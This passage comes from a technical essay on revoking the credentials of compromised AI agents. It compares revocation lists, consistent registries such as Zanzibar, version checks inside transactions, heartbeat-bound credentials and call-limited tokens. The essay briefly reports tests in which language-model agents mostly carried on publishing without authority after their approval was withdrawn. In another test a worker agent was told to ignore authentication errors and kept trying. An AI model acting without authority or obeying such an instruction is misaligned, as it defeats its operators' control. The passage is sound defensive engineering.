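| Reading individual customer records | Local list with an age limit | Refuse once the list is too old |
| Editing records that a backup can restore | Introspection with a one-second cache | Refuse, or hold the edit for later |
| Payments, deletions, bulk exports, changes to permissions | Introspection without a cache | Refuse |
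| Stopping a machine or cancelling a job | Signature and expiry | Allow |

In the last row, refusing may be less safe than accepting. If an agent supervises a pump and detects a leak, refusing its command to stop the pump could cause more damage than a compromised agent would by stopping it needlessly. The operator should decide for each command whether refusing is safer, since stopping some machines is itself dangerous.

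Bulk exports belong with payments even though they only read data, so sorting tools into "read" and "write" would put exports in the wrong group. Tools that accept free-form commands, such as database queries or shell scripts, are harder to sort because the gateway would have to check each command for deletions. It is safer to treat every call to such a tool as dangerous.

Uncached lookups are more practical if the gateway makes them only for calls in the dangerous group. If 1% of calls are in that group, the whole fleet at full speed needs 2,000 lookups a second instead of 200,000, and at one call a second per agent it needs 100. The compromised agent can still read low-risk data for up to 95 seconds after the revocation. It can make payments only until the revocation reaches the registry copy that the gateway checks, which takes up to five seconds, long enough for 100 payments at 20 calls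 a second.

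## Strongly consistent token registries

In the running example, a gateway that checks the registry for every payment can still accept up to 100 payments from a revoked agent, because the registry copy it reads may be five seconds behind. A strongly consistent registry removes this delay, because no check that starts after a revocation is confirmed can return "valid". This requires extra round trips between the copies, and some gateways get no answer when the network fails.

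### Majorities of five copies

Suppose the issuer keeps five copies of the registry, and each entry has a version number. The agent's entry is version 7, marked "valid". To revoke the agent, the issuer sends "version 8, revoked" to all five copies and reports success once three have stored it. To check a token, the issuer reads three copies and uses the entry with the highest version number.

If A, B and C stored the revocation, a check that reads C, D and E finds version 7 at D and E but version 8 at C, so it returns "revoked". No check can miss the revocation, because only two copies lack it and every check reads three. In general, if the issuer has *N* copies, stores each change on *W* of them and reads *R* for each check, the two sets always overlap when

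*W* + *R* > *N*

If the issuer stores each revocation on three of the registry's five copies and each check reads three, every check reads at least one copy that has the revocation, because 3 + 3 > 5. The registry keeps working with any two copies down. The issuer could instead store each revocation on all five copies and read only one. Checks would be faster, but a single failed copy would block every revocation.

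Overlap does not guarantee consistent answers if the issuer's server crashes partway through a revocation. If only copy A has stored the revocation, a check that reads A, B and C returns "revoked", but a later one that reads C, D and E returns "valid". An operator who saw the first result might close the incident while the agent still had access. The registry can prevent this by copying the newest version it finds to a majority of copies before it answers, which adds a round trip.

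Competing changes are harder to handle. Suppose an operator revokes the agent's token just as another administrator's script widens its permissions. Both changes start from version 7 of the token's record, and each writes its own version 8, one marked "revoked" and the other "valid, with wider permissions". If the registry keeps the version with the later timestamp, the script can restore the agent's access after the console has reported a successful revocation.

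### What a leader adds

Consensus protocols such as Paxos and Raft keep the copies of a registry consistent by putting all changes in a single order. In the usual design, the copies elect a leader, and every change goes through it. The leader gives each change the next position in a log, sends it to the other copies, and confirms it once a majority (including the leader) has stored it.

In the example, the leader records the revocation as version 8. The script's edit arrives next and is valid only if the entry is still at version 7, so the leader rejects it. The script has to read the entry again, and this time it finds that the agent is revoked.

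If the leader fails, the other copies elect a new one by majority vote. In Raft, a copy can win only if its log is at least as up to date as the logs of the copies that vote for it. Any majority includes at least one copy that stored the confirmed revocation, so the new leader must have it too.

An old leader that has lost contact with the other servers may still be running and still list the agent as valid. To avoid returning that outdated entry, a leader confirms with a majority of the servers that it is still the leader before it answers a check.

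### The cost in round trips

A strong check therefore takes two round trips, one between the gateway and the leader and one between the leader and a majority of the copies. A revocation also takes two, with the operator's console in place of the gateway. With five copies, the leader needs replies from only the two fastest of the other four.

The table assumes round trips of 1 millisecond within a region, 25 milliseconds between cities on one continent and 90 milliseconds across an ocean. It also assumes no site holds more than two of the five copies, so the registry survives the loss of any one site.

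| Where the copies are | Survives the loss of | Check from the leader's region | Check from across an ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three data centres in one region | A data centre | 2 ms | 91 ms |
| Three cities on one continent | A city | 26 ms | 115 ms |
| Three continents | A continent | 91 ms | 180 ms |

These delays matter mainly for checks, because a gateway may run one on every call. They hardly affect the revocation itself, since even a 180-millisecond delay allows an agent making 20 calls a second fewer than four more calls.

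A leader can skip the second round trip if the other copies are barred from electing a replacement for the next few seconds. A check from across an ocean then takes about 90 milliseconds wherever the other copies are, but the consistency guarantee depends on the copies' clocks running at nearly the same speed.

### When the network splits

In 2002, Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved the CAP theorem. Under this theorem, if the network can lose messages between copies of a registry, the registry cannot guarantee both strong consistency and an answer to every request that reaches a working copy.

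Suppose a registry has three copies in America and two in Europe, and a fault cuts the link between the two regions. The operator revokes the agent in America, where the three copies are a majority and can confirm the change. A gateway in Frankfurt then queries a European copy, which still lists the agent as valid because the revocation cannot reach it. That copy can either refuse to answer or wrongly return "valid".

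A strongly consistent token registry refuses to answer when a network failure prevents it from confirming that its data is current. The gateway checking the token must then either accept it unchecked (fail open) or reject it (fail closed), and failing open gives up the guarantee that revoked tokens are rejected. AWS chose availability over consistency for IAM, so a Region cut off from Northern Virginia keeps authorising calls from its own copy of the IAM data.

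Strong consistency can also prevent revocation. An operator in Frankfurt who can reach only the two European copies of the registry cannot revoke anything, because two copies are not a majority. With an eventually consistent registry, the operator could record the revocation locally and stop the agent at nearby gateways immediately. For an operator whose agents mostly work in one region, that may matter more than keeping the copies on different continents in agreement.

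### Leases

Leases let a gateway reuse a "valid" answer for a set time without weakening what a confirmed revocation means. Cary Gray and David Cheriton proposed them in 1989 for cached files. In a token registry, each "valid" answer would come with a lease of, say, ten seconds, during which the gateway can accept the token without another lookup. In exchange, the registry cannot confirm a revocation while any gateway holds a lease on that token. A revocation then works as follows:

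1. The registry stops granting leases on the agent's tokens.
2. It asks every gateway that holds such a lease to give it up.
3. It waits until each gateway has agreed or its lease has expired.
4. It confirms the revocation to the operator.

Revocation takes about a tenth of a second if all eight gateways respond, and up to ten seconds if one is unreachable. An ordinary ten-second cache has the same maximum delay, but even when the network is healthy, gateways that have cached the token as valid keep accepting it until the cache expires, and the console reports success before they stop.

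Parakhin warns that an authority which waits for every holder of a credential to respond will hang, or have to fail open, if a single agent is offline. Lease expiry limits that wait. He simulated an agent making 100 calls per time step. The agent made 500 unauthorised calls when the authority notified holders directly, with a network delay of five steps, and 6,000 when the credential expired after 60 steps. He calls the expiring credential a lease, but his version doesn't include a request from the authority to give it up early. Adding one should usually limit the agent to about 500 calls, and it would reach 6,000 only if the request failed to arrive.

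Leases make the registry do more work. If all 10,000 agents use all eight gateways, the registry must track up to 80,000 leases and renew about 8,000 a second. After a crash, it must wait for the longest lease to expire before it confirms any revocation, unless it kept its leases in storage that survived the crash.

The gateway's clock has to measure ten seconds accurately, but it does not have to show the right time. The gateway should start counting when it sends the request, because if it starts when the reply arrives, a slow reply could make its lease outlast the registry's record of it.

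### Google's Zanzibar

The best-documented large system of this kind is Google's Zanzibar, which decides who may open what in Google Drive, Photos, YouTube, Cloud and other products (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019). Zanzibar manages access control lists, which record each person's rights to each object, rather than tokens. But removing someone from a list raises the same problem as revoking a token.

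Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem. Alice removes Bob from a document's list, then asks Charlie to add new text. If Zanzibar checks Bob against a copy of the list from before his removal, he can read the new text. The same can happen with two lists. If Alice removes Bob from a folder and Charlie then moves documents into it, a check that applies the two changes in the wrong order lets Bob see the documents.

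Zanzibar keeps its access lists in Spanner, a Google database that gives each change a timestamp matching the real order of events. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a list, and Charlie then saves new text protected by that list. When Charlie saves, the application requests a check against the latest data and receives a "zookie", a short code that contains a timestamp. The application stores the zookie with the text and sends it to Zanzibar whenever someone tries to read that text. Zanzibar must then use data at least as recent as that timestamp, so every check on the new text takes Bob's removal into account.

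Most checks can still use a nearby copy, because most documents have not changed in the last few seconds. However, a zookie protects only content saved after the removal, so a removed user or a revoked agent may be able to open the old text for a little longer.

A zookie from the revocation itself would solve this, but a gateway that has not received notice of the revocation does not have that zookie. Zanzibar also checks against the latest data each time someone modifies content. This check is more useful for an agent that makes changes.

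Zanzibar stored more than two trillion list entries, copied them to over 30 locations, and served more than 10 million requests a second. Its five voting copies were in three metropolitan areas in the eastern and central United States, within 25 milliseconds of each other. Pang and colleagues measured response times over a week in December 2018. They counted checks separately if their zookies were less than ten seconds old, because these checks often needed a trip to another region.

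| Request | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check, zookie over 10 s old | 3.0 ms | 9.5 ms | 15 ms |
| Check, zookie under 10 s old | 2.9 ms | 60 ms | 76 ms |
| Change to a list | 127 ms | 233 ms | 401 ms |

Requiring fresh data had little effect on the speed of a typical check but made the slowest checks about five times slower. Checks that could use older data outnumbered those that needed fresh data by roughly 100 to 1, so few users would have noticed the slowdown.

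Zanzibar's availability stayed above 99.999% for three years, which is impressive for a strongly consistent system, but the time limits were generous. A check counted as successful if it was answered within 5 seconds, or within 15 seconds if it needed fresh data, because electing a new Spanner leader can take up to 10 seconds. A gateway that times out after one second would have more failed checks.

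SpiceDB, an open-source system modelled on Zanzibar, offers a similar choice. Its maker, AuthZed, says it starts from strong consistency and lets users relax this for better performance. Its version of the zookie, the ZedToken, also represents a point in time.

AuthZed explains that Zanzibar relies on Spanner's clocks to prevent the new enemy problem. SpiceDB can also run on other databases. If a database has less reliable timestamps, Alice's removal of Bob could appear later than Charlie's edit. SpiceDB needs extra safeguards on such databases, and operators should check that these safeguards cover the database they use.

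### Registries proposed for AI agents

Designers of registries for AI agents have mostly favoured availability over strong consistency. NANDA is a proposed index in which agents look up each other's addresses and credentials. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari et al., 2025) lists "sub-second revocation" among NANDA's guarantees and attributes it partly to credentials that last less than five minutes.

Expiry alone cannot bring the revocation delay below a second, since a revoked credential may not expire for minutes. NANDA also includes revocation lists that clients query during an interaction. These could achieve a sub-second delay, but only if clients fetched a current list for nearly every call.

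The index records can be cached, for an hour in one example, but this matters less because they mainly contain addresses and links. Updates use a CRDT, a data structure that lets each copy accept changes on its own and merge them later. Copies can keep working when the network splits, but they are only eventually consistent. Raskar and colleagues leave formal revocation protocols to future work, so sub-second revocation is better read as a goal than a property of the design.

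*OpenAgenet* (Xu, 2026) sets stricter rules for old data. Its central platform publishes numbered changes to "discovery nodes", which answer queries from their own copies. A node that has applied change 100 and then receives change 102 must stay at position 100 until it has dealt with 101. If it cannot confirm a credential's status, or its cache is too old, it should suspend sensitive actions or report the status as indeterminate. It may still display the old record, labelled as the last known state.

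A gap in the change numbers appears only when a later change arrives. If change 101 revokes an agent and nothing follows it, a node at position 100 appears up to date. Xu therefore combines the node's position with the latest position at the source and the time of the last successful update. This detects a stalled node, but not a revocation published since the last comparison. OpenAgenet is thus an eventually consistent registry that fails closed for sensitive actions. That design seems reasonable for a directory but too weak for a registry that authorises payments.

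### A cache in front of the registry

Strong consistency covers only the registry's own responses. If a gateway in the running example caches a "valid" response for ten seconds, a strongly consistent registry reduces the longest lag from 15 seconds to 10, and the agent can still make 200 calls in that time.

Google's products may show the same effect. Pang and colleagues say that Google Cloud's IAM service runs on Zanzibar, where a typical change takes about an eighth of a second. Yet Google Cloud estimates that a policy edit usually takes two minutes to take effect. Most of that delay probably comes from caches and other services above Zanzibar, although Google may have changed the design since 2019.

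Zanzibar's internal caches avoid this problem by storing each result with the time of its data. A check can reuse a cached result only if it needs data from exactly that time. Zanzibar rounds the times up to the next second or ten seconds so that many checks can share one result. A gateway could similarly store the registry's timestamp with each cached answer, then reuse the answer for harmless reads and make a new lookup for payments.

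### When the revocation arrives between the check and the effect

Even with no cache, a revocation can arrive after the gateway has checked the token but before the tool has acted. Security engineers call this a "time of check to time of use" race. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes it as a program making a security decision based on something it checked earlier, then acting as though it were still true. A payment might go like this:

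| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | The gateway checks the token, and the registry returns "valid" |
| 10 ms | The operator revokes the agent |
| 36 ms | The registry confirms the revocation |
| 50 ms | The payment tool writes the payment to its database |

The payment goes through 14 milliseconds after the confirmed revocation, although the registry worked correctly. Its guarantee covers checks that start after the confirmation, and the check for this payment had already finished.

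At 20 calls a second, with 50 milliseconds between check and effect, only about one call is in this gap at any moment, but if that call is a large payment, it may be enough for an attacker. The gap grows if the payment waits in a queue or for a person's approval, so queued work needs its own barriers.

Zanzibar also leaves this gap open, because the check on a content change does not have to run in the same transaction as the change (Pang et al.). That seems acceptable for an edit to a shared document, since someone can usually undo it.

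### Testing a version number in the same transaction

The solution is to check the agent's authority and carry out its action in a single operation. Suppose the payment tool uses the same database as the registry, and each agent's registry entry has a version number that increases whenever the agent's authority changes. The compromised agent's entry is at version 41.

1. The gateway's check returns "valid, version 41", and the gateway passes the number on with the payment.
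2. The payment tool starts a database transaction that writes the payment only if the agent's entry is still at version 41.
3. The operator's revocation, in its own transaction, changes the entry to "revoked, version 42".

The database handles the two transactions as if one came entirely before the other, so no payment can occur after a confirmed revocation. If the revocation comes first, the payment tool finds version 42 and writes nothing. If the payment comes first, the agent still had authority at that point.

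Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, calls such a number an "authority epoch". In one example, a trading agent's order is approved under epoch 41 and waits in a queue. While it waits, new evidence leads the system to reduce the agent's trading limit, which moves the epoch to 42, so the enforcement point rejects the order. Shajari tested such rejections at a local gateway in front of a simulated broker. With a real broker, a revocation could still arrive after an order has passed the gateway but before it reaches the broker, and Shajari acknowledges that the strength of the protection depends on how the final step commits the effect.

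Comparing the numbers and writing must be one indivisible step. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) points out that otherwise another change can occur between the two, even if the comparison comes just before the write.

The transaction also has to test the right version number. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, gives the example of an agent that prepares a software release and then loses its approval. The software has not changed, so a test of its version passes and the release goes out. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (2026) makes the same point about policies and budgets held outside the system that the agent is changing.

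Rechecking an agent's permission before a write does not by itself prevent the write from overwriting newer data. In a live test for *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, the software that carried out an agent's approved write rechecked the permission version but not the file version, and it overwrote newer work from another session. This was a single run, but it shows why a transaction should check both the agent's authority and the current state of whatever it is about to change.

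In a test by Santos-Grueiro, coding agents on the OpenHands platform had their approval to publish to production withdrawn. A publishing service that checked only the software's version carried out all twelve revoked releases, while one that also checked the approval at the moment of publication carried out none. In a separate test, five language models mostly went ahead without authority when nothing alerted them to the change, even if they had a tool that would have revealed it. The service should therefore check the approval itself rather than rely on the agent's instructions, especially as a compromised agent may ignore them.

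Santos-Grueiro found that his monitor added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds, compared with a service that did its own authorisation.

The registry and the payment tool often have separate databases, and one transaction cannot cover both. For this case, Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a short-lived, single-use reservation for one exact effect. The payment tool uses up the reservation in the same transaction that writes the payment. A reservation is in effect a lease on a single call, so the registry has to cancel it, or wait until it is used or expires, before confirming a revocation. If reservations last two seconds, an operator may have to wait that long for confirmation.

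No database transaction can cover an email or a transfer to another bank, because these take effect outside the operator's systems. The operator can protect the database entry that triggers the transfer, but the transfer itself happens later. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* recommends refusing irreversible effects if the receiving system cannot check the agent's authority as it acts.

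### Reserving strong checks for high-impact calls

Strong checks on every call would add substantial load and delay in the running example. Suppose the 10,000 agents each make one call a second, spread evenly over the gateways, and 1% of calls are high-impact, such as payments and deletions. The registry's five copies are in three American cities. A strong check takes 26 milliseconds from the five gateways in the leader's region and 115 milliseconds from the three in Europe.

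The table compares three designs, including what happens if the European gateways lose contact with America for ten minutes.

| | Revocation list only | Strong check for high-impact calls | Strong check for every call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong checks per second | 0 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Average delay added per call | None | 0.6 ms | 59 ms |
| Legitimate calls refused in a ten-minute split | 0 | 22,500 | 2.25 million |
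| Most high-impact calls after revocation | 1,900 | 0 | 0 |
| Most low-risk calls after revocation | 1,900 | 1,800 | 0 |

The zeros in the last two rows hold if each tool checks the agent's version in the same transaction as the effect and the network is working. Low-risk calls fall from 1,900 to 1,800 in the middle column because the issuer now compiles the revocation list from up-to-date entries, which saves five seconds. The count of refused calls excludes calls from agents whose tokens expire during the split.

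The middle design looks best for most operators. It requires 1% of the lookups and prevents every payment after a confirmed revocation, but the compromised agent can continue low-risk reads for up to 90 seconds. During a split, an agent using a European gateway could continue those reads until its token expired, which would take at most 15 minutes.

These figures depend heavily on the share of calls that count as high-impact. At 10% instead of 1%, the registry would handle 1,000 strong checks a second, the average delay would rise to about 6 milliseconds, and a ten-minute split would block 225,000 legitimate calls. An operator can reduce the delay by putting the payment tool and its gateway in the leader's region. The check then takes 26 milliseconds even for an agent in Europe, but that agent still cannot make payments while the link is down.

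## Credentials that need a heartbeat or run out after a number of calls

A gateway's choice between failing open and failing closed matters less if an agent's credential soon stops working by itself. Ordinary expiry does this, but the issuer has to keep renewing every agent's token. Two papers from 2026 propose alternatives. In one, the credential works only while the agent's parent keeps sending a signed message, and in the other, it stops working after a set number of calls.

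### How the heartbeat scheme works

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) addresses agents that create other agents. In Deochake's hypothetical example, a coding assistant starts 50 sub-agents to patch a production codebase and gives each one write access. The assistant begins to produce patches with security flaws, so the operator shuts it down. But the sub-agents hold tokens that last an hour, and they keep deploying the faulty code until those tokens expire.

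In his scheme, a sub-agent (the child) can use its credential only together with a recent signed message from the agent that created it (the parent). This message is the *heartbeat*. With the settings he recommends, the scheme works as follows:

1. The parent derives a private key for each child from a secret of its own and the child's identifier. It gives the child this key and a credential, which includes a fingerprint of the child's identifier and the parent's public heartbeat key.
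2. Every ten seconds, the parent signs a heartbeat with a separate private key that no child ever receives. The heartbeat contains the number of the current ten-second period, or epoch. All the children get the same heartbeat.
3. When a child makes a call, the gateway sends it a random number. The child signs this number together with its latest heartbeat and sends back the result and its credential.
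4. The gateway checks that the heartbeat is no more than three epochs old, that the parent signed it, that the fingerprint in the credential matches this parent, and that the child signed the random number.

The gateway needs only a clock and its stored copy of the parent's public key to do all this. When the operator shuts down the parent, the heartbeats stop and the children's credentials expire without anyone sending the gateways a revocation.

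The published algorithm does not check a signature on the credential. Anyone can compute the fingerprint from public values, so an attacker with a current heartbeat could write a credential for their own key. Deochake's OAuth version closes this gap because the credential is a signed JWT, and the gateway runs the standard JWT checks first. He suggests letting the JWT last 24 hours, since the heartbeat determines when access ends. But a gateway that runs only the standard checks would then accept a revoked agent for up to a day, so the operator has to be sure that every gateway has the new software.

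### How long access lasts after the heartbeats stop

Suppose the parent signs a heartbeat at noon and the operator shuts it down a moment later. The gateway counts whole epochs and accepts the heartbeat through three more of them, until 40 seconds past noon. In general,

*longest lag* = *maximum heartbeat age* + *heartbeat interval* + *clock error*

With accurate clocks this is 30 + 10 = 40 seconds, or 800 calls in the running example. If the operator had shut the parent down just before the next heartbeat was due, the same heartbeat would have lasted only 30 more seconds. For a child that always holds the newest heartbeat, the average is therefore 35 seconds.

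Tokens with a 40-second lifetime would give the same maximum, but the issuer would have to renew 250 of them a second for 10,000 agents. A parent with 10,000 children signs one heartbeat every ten seconds. Each heartbeat is 168 bytes, so sending it to all the children takes about 168 kB a second. I think this saving is the scheme's best feature, and it applies even when the network is up.

The saving comes from giving every child the same heartbeat, which makes it hard to stop just one of them. Deochake proposes that the parent stop sending heartbeats to a revoked child. But the heartbeat doesn't identify the child, so the revoked agent can use a copy from any sibling. In one of his delivery methods, agents forward heartbeats to each other, so the revoked agent would probably receive them anyway.

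The parent could instead sign a separate heartbeat for each child. With a shared heartbeat, an operator whose 10,000 agents have the same parent would have to stop all of them to stop the compromised one. Deochake measured 0.052 milliseconds to generate a heartbeat, so generating 10,000 would take about half a second of computing in every ten-second epoch. That is manageable, but the gateway would also have to check which child each heartbeat was for. The running example's figure of 800 calls assumes separate heartbeats.

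### What the experiments found

Deochake measured a lag of 39.2 seconds against the 40-second bound. With a two-second heartbeat interval, the lag was 7.8 seconds against a bound of 8. In one stress test, a grandchild kept access for 8.16 seconds when the bound was 8. He counts this as a pass, although it exceeds the bound. The excess is small and may come from how the test measured time.

He also tried the scheme on five worker agents running GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model. The workers made tool calls continuously, and he then killed their parent.

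| Credential | Calls after the parent stopped | Period |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour OAuth token | 175 | 44.7 s, with the tokens still valid |
| Heartbeat | 48 | 11.9 s, then no more |

The bound in this test was 20 seconds. The five workers together made about four calls a second in both cases, so the whole difference comes from how long their access lasted. At that rate, the one-hour tokens would have allowed about 14,000 calls.

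In another test, a worker received an instruction to ignore authentication errors and carry on. With only guardrails, which are filters on what a model reads and writes, 20 calls succeeded after the shutdown. With heartbeats, the worker kept trying and all ten of its attempts failed. This is expected because the gateway does not rely on the agent's cooperation. Authentication added 0.7% to the time the agents spent on five ordinary tasks.

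The largest test with language models had 49 agents in four levels: a root, three coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. After Deochake killed the root, all the others lost access within 16 seconds, and the sub-workers lost it no later than the coordinators. But the published algorithm checks only the caller's immediate parent, so a compromised coordinator could preserve its workers' access by sending them heartbeats after the root had stopped. To prevent this, the gateway has to check a heartbeat from every level above the caller. Deochake does say that deeper hierarchies need one more signature check per level.

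### Legitimate agents that miss a heartbeat

An agent that receives no heartbeats loses access even if no one has revoked it. Deochake simulated 100 child agents over 100 epochs to find out how often this would happen.

| Heartbeats lost | Legitimate attempts refused |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.15% |
| 20% | 0.39% |
| 30% | 1.24% |

He says the rates are low because a child has to miss four heartbeats in a row. At 10% loss, the probability of that is 0.1^4, or 0.01%, well below the 0.15% in the table. Most of the remaining refusals probably come from the start of the simulation, when some children had not yet received a heartbeat, which would account for about 0.11%. An agent that is already running should therefore have a lower refusal rate than the table shows.

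But real networks often lose many messages together. If the parent crashes, or its link fails for 40 seconds, every child loses access, and Deochake accepts that this makes the scheme too fragile for critical work. To reduce this risk, the parent can sign heartbeats for later epochs and distribute them in advance. With three spare heartbeats, refusals at 10% loss fell to 0.01%. But a revoked child can use the spares too, so the longest delay before revocation takes effect rises from 40 seconds to 70, or 1,400 calls. Renewing ordinary tokens early has the same trade-off.

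### Where the figure of 90 comes from

Deochake reports a 90-fold reduction in how long agents keep access compared with OAuth. The figure is 3,600 seconds divided by 40, so it applies to a one-hour token at a gateway that never checks for revocation. Other comparisons give very different results.

| Compared with | Longest lag | Ratio to the heartbeat's 40 s |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour token, no revocation check | 3,600 s | 90 |
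| 15-minute token, no revocation check | 905 s | 23 |
| Five-minute certificate | 300 s | 7.5 |
| Revocation list in the running example | 95 s | 2.4 |
| Introspection without a cache | 5 s | 0.125 |

His own comparison gives introspection a lag of 15 to 60 minutes, but that is the token's lifetime and does not apply to a gateway that checks every call with the issuer. When such a gateway can reach the issuer, it cuts off a revoked agent eight times sooner than the heartbeat does. When it can't, the heartbeat is better because it still ends access within 40 seconds. I would base the case for the scheme on that advantage, not on the figure of 90.

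### Clocks and stolen keys

The gateway measures a heartbeat's age by its own clock. In Deochake's tests, a gateway whose clock was 30 seconds slow accepted a child for 70 seconds after the parent stopped. If the clock is more than 30 seconds fast, the gateway refuses everyone. He argues that depending on a clock is still better than depending on a network, because an ordinary clock left uncorrected drifts by only about 1.7 seconds a day. A gateway cut off from the network for a week would add about 12 seconds to the lag. This argument is convincing for accidental drift, but an attacker who can set the gateway's clock back, for example by imitating its time server, could keep an old heartbeat valid for much longer.

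An attacker who steals the parent's heartbeat key can sign heartbeats indefinitely. The operator then has to tell every gateway to stop trusting that key, which is an ordinary revocation with the usual delays. Deochake therefore assumes the key is in secure hardware. As with key-bound tokens, an attacker who controls the parent's software could still have the hardware sign heartbeats in advance, so the hardware would need a trustworthy clock and a rule against signing far ahead.

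*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) accepts that heartbeats can cut off a whole hierarchy, given certain assumptions about timing and keys. Zhu and Wang add that such credentials work only if every use is checked and the check also covers any further credentials the agent has created.

### How fast agents call tools

The 40-second lag allows 800 calls only if the agent makes 20 a second. Measurements of single agents are far lower.

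*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob et al., 2026) recorded about 430,000 tool calls by two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, in the everyday work of 43 developers. An average request took 4.3 minutes and 10.8 tool calls, or one call every 24 seconds. Slow tools account for much of that time, as the 4% of calls that lasted longer than a minute took up 85% of the time spent on tools. The median model response took 4.9 seconds, so an agent using quick tools could make a call roughly every five seconds.

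*Held While Waiting* (2026) gives a similar figure from a small test. The median wait was 4.23 seconds for a response from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and 0.97 seconds for a web request standing in for a tool call. Together, one model response and one web request take 5.2 seconds.

| Agent | Calls per second | Calls in 40 s | Time to make 50 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent, average request | 0.04 | 2 | 20 minutes |
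| *Held While Waiting*, one model call per tool call | 0.19 | 8 | 4 minutes |
| One of Deochake's workers | 0.8 | 32 | 1 minute |
| Running example | 20 | 800 | 2.5 seconds |

Many of the coding agents' calls read local files or run local commands, which need no access token, so the rate at a gateway would be lower still. But one command can run a script that sends thousands of requests. Zhu and colleagues found that agents used tools most often to run commands, so a compromised coding agent could easily send requests much faster than the table shows.

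A thief's script is likely to make calls faster than a healthy agent does, so a time limit on a credential gives the thief more calls. This is the argument for limiting the number of calls.

### Tokens as copies in a processor's memory

Parakhin arrives at call limits by comparing tokens to processor caches, where a coherence protocol has to stop cores from using outdated copies. A common protocol gives each copy one of four states, which he matches to permissions. A *modified* copy corresponds to a permission that the agent may pass on, an *exclusive* copy to one that only this agent holds, a *shared* copy to one that several agents hold, and an *invalid* copy to one that has been revoked. Hardware designers also track the interval between sending an invalidation and receiving the acknowledgement. He points out that a revoked agent does its damage during this interval, and that an analysis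 which treats revocation as instantaneous leaves it out.

Processors limit the use of outdated copies in several ways, which he translates into four strategies for revocation. If the agent makes *v* calls per unit of time, the most calls it can make after revocation are:

| Strategy | Most calls after revocation | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Let the credential expire | *v* × lifetime | 6,000 |
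| Check at intervals | *v* × (network delay + checking interval) | 2,400 |
| Notify at once | *v* × network delay | 500 |
| Limit the credential to *n* calls | *n* | 50 |

The last bound is the only one that does not contain *v*. Parakhin states it as a theorem with a short proof. If the agent has used *k* of its *n* calls when the operator revokes it, it can make the remaining *n* − *k* calls before it needs a new credential, which the issuer refuses. It therefore makes at most *n* calls after the revocation, however fast it works. If the revocation comes at a random point, it makes about *n*/2 calls on average.

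Unlike processor cores, which all follow the protocol, a compromised agent has no reason to discard a token when someone declares it invalid. The theorem therefore holds only if something other than the agent enforces the limit.

### What the simulation adds

The 6,000 for expiry and the 500 for direct notice are the earlier figures. Parakhin tested the other two strategies on the same agent, which made 100 calls per time step, or tick, with a checking interval of 23 ticks and a call limit of 50. Nothing in this scenario is random, so all ten runs of each strategy gave the same number, and the results confirm little beyond the multiplication.

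One of them reports an exact match for periodic checks, but his calculation uses a network delay of one tick instead of the five in his list of settings. With five ticks, the formula gives 2,800 calls, not 2,400.

The simulated agent also counts its own calls and requests renewal when it has none left, which a compromised agent could not be trusted to do.

Parakhin's other two scenarios are less favourable to call limits than the headline result suggests. In a simulated bank with ten slower agents, a limit of 60 calls led to an average of 32.3 unauthorised calls. Ordinary expiry led to 29.9, though its credentials happened to have only 20 ticks left at revocation, and immediate notice led to 14.9. In a scenario where a monitor detected unusual behaviour, the call limit allowed 16 calls and expiry allowed 2,951, which he presents as a 184-fold reduction. But credentials lasted 3,000 ticks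 and the simulation stopped after 300, so a longer run would have produced a larger ratio.

### A call limit against a very short lifetime

In the main scenario, the call limit reduced unauthorised calls by a factor of 120, from 6,000 to 50, but required 120 times as many renewals. An agent making 100 calls a tick uses up a 50-call limit in half a tick, whereas the time-limited credential needed renewal once every 60 ticks. A lifetime of half a tick would have given the same protection with the same number of renewals.

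Parakhin puts the overhead at 2% because one call in 50 needs a renewal, but that figure is a share of calls, not time. If a renewal takes one tick, as he assumes, an agent that waits for it works for half a tick and then waits for a whole one. In the running example, 50 calls take 2.5 seconds and a renewal might take 0.1 seconds, which would add a delay of about 4%.

The two methods differ when the call rate changes. The table compares a 50-call limit with a 2.5-second lifetime for 10,000 agents, assuming agents renew each token when it expires and the issuer's records are up to date.

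| Calls per second, each agent | Most calls after revocation, 50-call limit | Most calls after revocation, 2.5 s lifetime | Renewals per second, 50-call limit | Renewals per second, 2.5 s lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 1 | 40 | 4,000 |
| 1 | 50 | 3 | 200 | 4,000 |
| 20 | 50 | 50 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 250 | 20,000 | 4,000 |

At 20 calls a second, a short lifetime and a call limit give the same protection and add the same overhead. For slower agents, the short lifetime protects better but adds far more overhead, and for faster agents the call limit does.

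A real fleet would probably mix these rows. If 9,999 healthy agents make one call a second and a thief makes 100, the call limit holds the thief to 50 calls and needs about 200 renewals a second. The short lifetime allows the thief 250 calls and needs 4,000 renewals a second. At the average call rate in *TraceLab*, a 50-call limit would need only about eight renewals a second, compared with 11 for the running example's 15-minute tokens. The case for call limits is therefore quite strong, but it depends on healthy agents making calls slowly, not on the 120-fold figure.

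Parakhin recommends against time-limited credentials for agents that make more than about ten calls a second. Few single agents seem to be that fast in ordinary use, so the recommendation makes more sense if it applies to how fast a thief could make calls with the credential.

### Conditions for the limit to hold

An agent could get round the limit by collecting credentials. If the issuer grants a new credential before the agent has used up the previous one, an attacker could gather 20 before revocation and make 1,000 calls afterwards. To prevent this, the issuer has to confirm that the old credential is used up before granting another, or gateways have to refuse the old one once they have seen a newer one.

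A call limit also has no deadline. A revoked agent with 30 calls left could save them for a month, by which time the operator may have stopped watching. The credential therefore needs an expiry time as well.

The agent's speed matters again if the issuer reads an outdated copy of the registry. In the running example, a revoked agent could go on getting renewals through the slow copy for five seconds. It would make 100 calls in that time and up to 50 more with its last credential:

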